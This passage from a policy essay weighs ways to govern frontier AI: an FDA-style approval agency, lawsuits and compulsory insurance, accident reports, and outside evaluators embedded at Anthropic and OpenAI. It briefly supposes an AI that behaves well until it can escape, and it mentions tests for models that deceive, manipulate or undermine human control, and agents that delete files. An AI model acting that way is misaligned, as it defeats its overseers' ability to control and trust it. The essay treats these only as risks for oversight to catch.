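- **Free speech.** Control over models that produce text would let politicians interfere with what people read.

They would rather have existing agencies deal with particular uses of AI, and fill gaps only where the risks are high and neither the market nor current law controls them.

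The expertise objection is persuasive against an agency that reviews all AI, but much less so against one that reviews only the most capable models. Testing whether a model can help make a biological weapon takes the same skills whether a record company or a police force uses the model. A narrow agency could also review only the updates that add dangerous abilities, though it would need reliable tests to identify them.

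The objection about regulatory capture is harder to answer. AI Now, which is far more sympathetic to regulation than R Street, gives evidence of capture at the FDA. By one 2022 estimate, company fees pay for 65% of the agency's work, and the FDA negotiates with those companies over how to spend the money. Scott Gottlieb joined the board of the drug company Pfizer within four months of announcing his resignation as head of the FDA. Congress could fund an AI agency from taxes instead, but it could also cut the budget whenever the agency angered a powerful company. The agency would still need to hire people who understood frontier models, and most of them work for developers.

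The Cato Institute adds that a president could use the power to approve models to punish companies he disliked, a danger it considers especially great for AI because models produce opinions as well as software. The White House's withdrawal of Fable makes this fear more credible, but it shows that political interference doesn't require an approval agency. Cato wants Congress to replace the improvised system with a law that covers only significant risks and limits officials' power. Supporters of a narrow agency want something similar, although Cato still opposes FDA-style approval.

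Such a law would have to be explicit. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended the practice of accepting an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear law. AI Now therefore advises Congress to spell out any new agency's powers. Explicit powers would be harder to abuse, but the agency might have to wait for Congress whenever the technology changed in a way the law didn't anticipate.

### Could lawsuits and insurance do the job?

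For simple medical devices, the threat of lawsuits may have partly replaced review before sale. The method depends on the company being able to pay. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell showed that a company takes too little care when it could cause more damage than it is worth. Ignoring other motives, such as reputation, it will pay for a safety measure only if the cost is less than:

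fall in the chance of an accident × the damage or the company's total worth, whichever is smaller

Dean Ball gives the example of an $800 billion developer that could cause $5 trillion of damage. A safety measure that cut the chance of that disaster from 2% to 1% would be worth $50 billion to society (1% of $5 trillion) but only $8 billion to the company (1% of $800 billion). If the measure cost $20 billion, the company would have no financial reason to buy it. An unbounded disaster makes the problem worse, since there might be no court left to hear the case.

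Compulsory insurance could partly fix this. If the developer had to insure itself for the full $5 trillion, a fair premium would be $100 billion at a 2% risk and $50 billion at a 1% risk. Spending $20 billion on the safety measure would then save the developer $50 billion in premiums. An insurer would also have a reason to inspect the developer, much as a regulator would.

Nobody could sell that policy, because the world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, have less than $1 trillion of capital in total. American law requires less cover for nuclear power. Reactor owners insure each site for about $500 million and share the cost of larger accidents up to a total of roughly $16 billion, and the law protects them from claims beyond that. A similar scheme for AI could pay for ordinary accidents and serious cyberattacks, but would leave the developer with little financial reason to prevent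 anything much larger.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that courts could add punitive damages when an AI system causes limited harm in a way that might easily have been catastrophic. The company would then pay for the catastrophic risk it took while it still existed and had money.

Suppose the same carelessness creates a 1 in 100 chance of a $100 million accident and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected damage from the catastrophe is $1 billion. To make the company bear that cost through the smaller accident, a court would have to add $100 billion in punitive damages, or 1,000 times the harm done, because the accident has only a 1 in 100 chance of happening. The Supreme Court ruled in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely reach even ten times the compensation.

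The court would also need to know the chance of a catastrophe, which regulators don't know. And the method works only if small accidents come before the catastrophe, but an AI that behaved well until it could escape might never cause a small accident.

Even ordinary claims may fail, because victims have to show that the AI system caused their injury. AI Now considers this a serious barrier, since several companies may have contributed to one product. Lawsuits are still useful when harm is limited, and an approval agency wouldn't need to replace them.

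### Watching for harm after release

AI Now calls review before sale the most powerful stage of FDA regulation, because a company can't earn anything from its product until it satisfies the agency. The agency's influence drops sharply once the product is on the market. Carpenter and Ezell cite research on drugs the FDA approved in 2008, which found that companies had completed only 26 of 85 promised follow-up studies five years later.

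Recalls can also be slow even when everyone cooperates. *Certified Safe* recounts that the FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to track down shipments of the poisonous medicine that led to the 1938 drug law. Because the number of bottles could not grow, they eventually recovered the remaining 234 gallons, but too late for many patients.

An AI agency could still learn a lot from accident reports, especially about chatbots that give dangerous medical advice or agents that delete files. Developers can correct a model on their own servers for every user at once, which is faster than removing an implant. But accident reports help only after an accident has happened, so they cannot protect society from one it would not survive.

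### Evaluators inside the companies

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had promised in September to give evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and compared them to government supervisors who work inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had started. Anthropic explained that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, but that outsiders can examine the evidence and publish their conclusions.

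Six METR employees use Anthropic's equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero explains in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require them to remove sensitive information.

OpenAI's programme is narrower. In November, the company announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine human control during training, testing and internal use. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

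Altman had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that it fell short of the promise but welcomed it because the evaluators were credible and OpenAI had admitted them voluntarily. The pilot improves on the arrangement in June, when METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and its report needed OpenAI's approval. Apollo can now also tell the public what it was not allowed to examine.

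| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI | FDA and a Class III device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of access | The company's permission | The company's permission | The law |
| What they can examine | Much of what an employee can | Agreed topics, for a limited time in at least two cases | The full application, the trial data and the factory |
| Control over publication | Anthropic can require redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays | The FDA publishes its own summary |
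| Power to stop a release | None | None | Yes |

Developers' power to redact has already limited what an outside assessment could publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, since publishing the details could make a race more dangerous. But the redactions also mean that readers have to trust METR's judgement, whereas anyone can read in the FDA's summary how many Trilogy patients died and which wear test the valve failed.

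Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR shares a research centre with some employees of AI companies, and has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to such employees. Gyges argues that accounting rules would disqualify auditors with similar connections. METR also has too few people, and Anthropic can take away any power METR has over it. By contrast, American government agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners by Carpenter and Ezell's count, and banks can't dismiss them.

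Gyges is right about the lack of authority, but goes too far in suggesting that the arrangement looks like an attempt to evade oversight. Evaluators who can publish warnings can embarrass a company, alert legislators and give employees a reason to object. They also make testing and development more visible, and approval requires both to be visible, among other conditions.

Apollo Research accepts in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that the evaluations may achieve little if companies ignore the findings when they make decisions. Congress could make access compulsory and give an agency the power to act on the findings. Until it does, an evaluator who discovers a dangerous model can warn the public, but the company can still release it unless the White House issues another ad hoc order like the one that stopped Fable.
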